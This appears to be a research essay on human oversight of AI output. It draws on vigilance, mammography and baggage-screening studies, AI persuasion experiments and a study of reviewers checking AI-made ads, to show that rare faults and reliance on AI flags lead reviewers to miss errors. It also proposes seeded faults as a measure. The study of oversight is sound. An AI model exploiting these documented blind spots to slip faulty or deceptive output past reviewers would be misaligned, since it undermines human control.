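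Newer models are better at the second step. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. That makes each conversation more valuable to a campaign, but the campaign still has to get people to start one.

People sometimes bring up politics with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* estimates that about half a percent of conversations in April and May 2026 were political, and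 that only 3% of those ended in advice. Holding a primary election raised a state's share by about 20%. These conversations are rare, but someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate may care more about the answer than someone paid to discuss a randomly chosen policy.

### Long shifts and rare faults

People who check AI output all day, like radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists, search large amounts of ordinary material for occasional problems. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times in laboratories. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the subject but found only four that had looked for it in real work.

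Their own study covered mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts. The share of cancers that the experts detected didn't change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their reading time also fell, from 74 seconds per case to 55. A researcher who used reading time to measure engagement would have concluded that the experts' work was getting worse.

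Evidence from airports is mixed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study in which baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster. The difference may be due to control over the work, since the radiologists set their own pace and the screeners on the longer shift could stop when they wanted.

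People miss targets more often when they are rare, even when the people looking aren't tired. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of cases in the queue were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

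The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists thought they were examining real patients. In other search tasks, people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence to report a problem. An attention check would not identify these people as disengaged.

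An oversight study in which half or more of the AI's answers are wrong could therefore make human review look much safer than it is. If an employee reviewed 10,000 answers and 1% were faulty, the employee would miss 12 faulty answers at the laboratory's miss rate and 30 at the clinic's.

### Seeded test cases

The inserted mammograms were seeded test cases, meaning cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into real work. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for using it: screeners see threats more often, they get feedback that real work almost never provides, and managers can measure how many threats they catch. The idea is older than airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales cite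 remarks from 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Seeded cases also let an organisation estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss:

real faults ≈ real faults found ÷ share of seeded faults found.

If reviewers catch 80% of seeded faults and find 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real faults and they missed ten. This estimate works only if the seeded faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If the real ones are harder and reviewers catch only half of them, there were 80 and they missed 40. The estimate also needs many seeded faults. For a reviewer who catches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%.

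Seeding can improve people's detection of rare targets as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to find a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding extra trials that always contained a target, and showing students where it was after they answered, raised detection on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms.

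The benefit depended on which targets the researchers seeded. In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters in the extra trials, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, rather than inspecting more shapes. A company that seeds only obvious factual errors might therefore help its reviewers catch those errors but not deceptive reasoning.

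Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. A countdown that delays judges' answers about a debate transcript may likewise do little to help them find a rare false claim.

These were laboratory tasks with students. Airports can't easily measure whether fake threats improve the detection of real ones, because real ones are rare. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial. Reviewers could also spot a seeded AI mistake, for example if someone wrote it in a different style from the AI's.

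### Reviewing AI-made advertisements

Recent evidence about people who review AI output at work is thin. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at Anoki, which generates 15-second video advertisements from product listings. Reviewers looked for mistakes such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. AI judges flagged possible problems, and the reviewers had to accept or reject each flag.

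One reviewer checked 60 ads with the AI's findings on screen, then checked the same ads two weeks later without them. In the second session, the reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the AI's findings, the reviewer had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in the same groups.

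This looks like fading attention, but the evidence comes from one person in an exploratory analysis, and reviewing the same ads again may have been boring. The steady marks in the earlier session don't prove that the reviewer was attentive either. Accepting an AI finding automatically marked the scene as faulty, so someone who accepted most findings without looking would also have produced a steady rate.

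The AI judge's error rates give a rough idea of who was right. On 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output, the AI flagged 90% of the faulty scenes and 33% of the good ones. It flagged 70% of scenes in the main set of 120 ads, so if its error rates were the same there, about 65% of those scenes were faulty. Two reviewers who worked on half of these ads without the AI's findings marked only 26% of scenes as faulty on average, so they probably missed many real faults. A majority of reviewers who saw the findings marked 58%. However, the labelled scenes excluded cases on which people disagreed, so the AI may have made more mistakes on the main set.

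Spending more time on an ad didn't close the gap between reviewers with and without AI findings. Reviewers without findings who spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad marked 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority with findings on the same ads. Anoki could distinguish reviewers who are helped by the findings from those who rely on them too much by planting faults that the AI judge misses and false findings on good scenes. An attentive reviewer should catch some of the planted faults and reject most of the false findings.

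### Capability or typical behaviour

Before deciding whom to exclude, researchers need to decide whether they want to know what attentive people can do or what a typical audience or reviewer will do.

Researchers have good reasons to study attentive people. A developer testing whether its model could manipulate someone has to consider the people who do listen, and there may be more of them as chatbots become a normal source of political information. In oversight, attentive judges show whether a task is possible at all. If they can't find a fault after a careful search, reminders and bonuses are unlikely to help.

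A government estimating how a biased chatbot would affect an election has to include people who never discuss politics with it. Similarly, a company that relies on employees to approve an AI's actions needs to know how many faults they miss during ordinary work.

| Decision | To learn what attentive people can do | To learn what typical people will do |
|---|---|---|
| Bots and duplicate accounts | Exclude | Exclude |
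| People who fail a screener before assignment | Exclude | Keep |
| People who skim after assignment | Keep in the main result and estimate the complier effect separately | Keep |
| People who leave early | Follow up or calculate bounds | Treat leaving as part of the result and still try to measure the outcome |
| People who use another chatbot | Prevent it | Allow it if people could do so in real life |
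| Share of faulty cases | High enough to measure skill | As low as in real work |

When participants pay full attention, AI persuasion usually looks more dangerous and human oversight looks safer. Screening out skimmers is therefore cautious in a study of whether AI could manipulate people, but it can give false reassurance in a study of whether people will catch an AI's mistakes. Attention can also make persuasion look less dangerous, because an attentive person may be better at spotting a bad argument.

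Even if a paid study keeps participants who skim, it differs from a field study because people disengage for different reasons. A Prolific participant may skim to earn more per hour, while a voter ignores a political message out of boredom and a radiologist stops searching because cancers are rare. Researchers also can't estimate the effect in the field by simply multiplying the effect on attentive people by the share of people a message reaches. For the hidden chatbot, that would give 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations, more than five times the effect Velez and colleagues found.

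The mammography experiment shows how to study both questions with the same material. A company could slip 100 AI answers, half of them with known faults, into its employees' normal work over several months. Later, it could give the same answers to some of those employees in a quiet session where they know that many are faulty. The first result would estimate how many faults employees miss in practice, and the second how many they can find.
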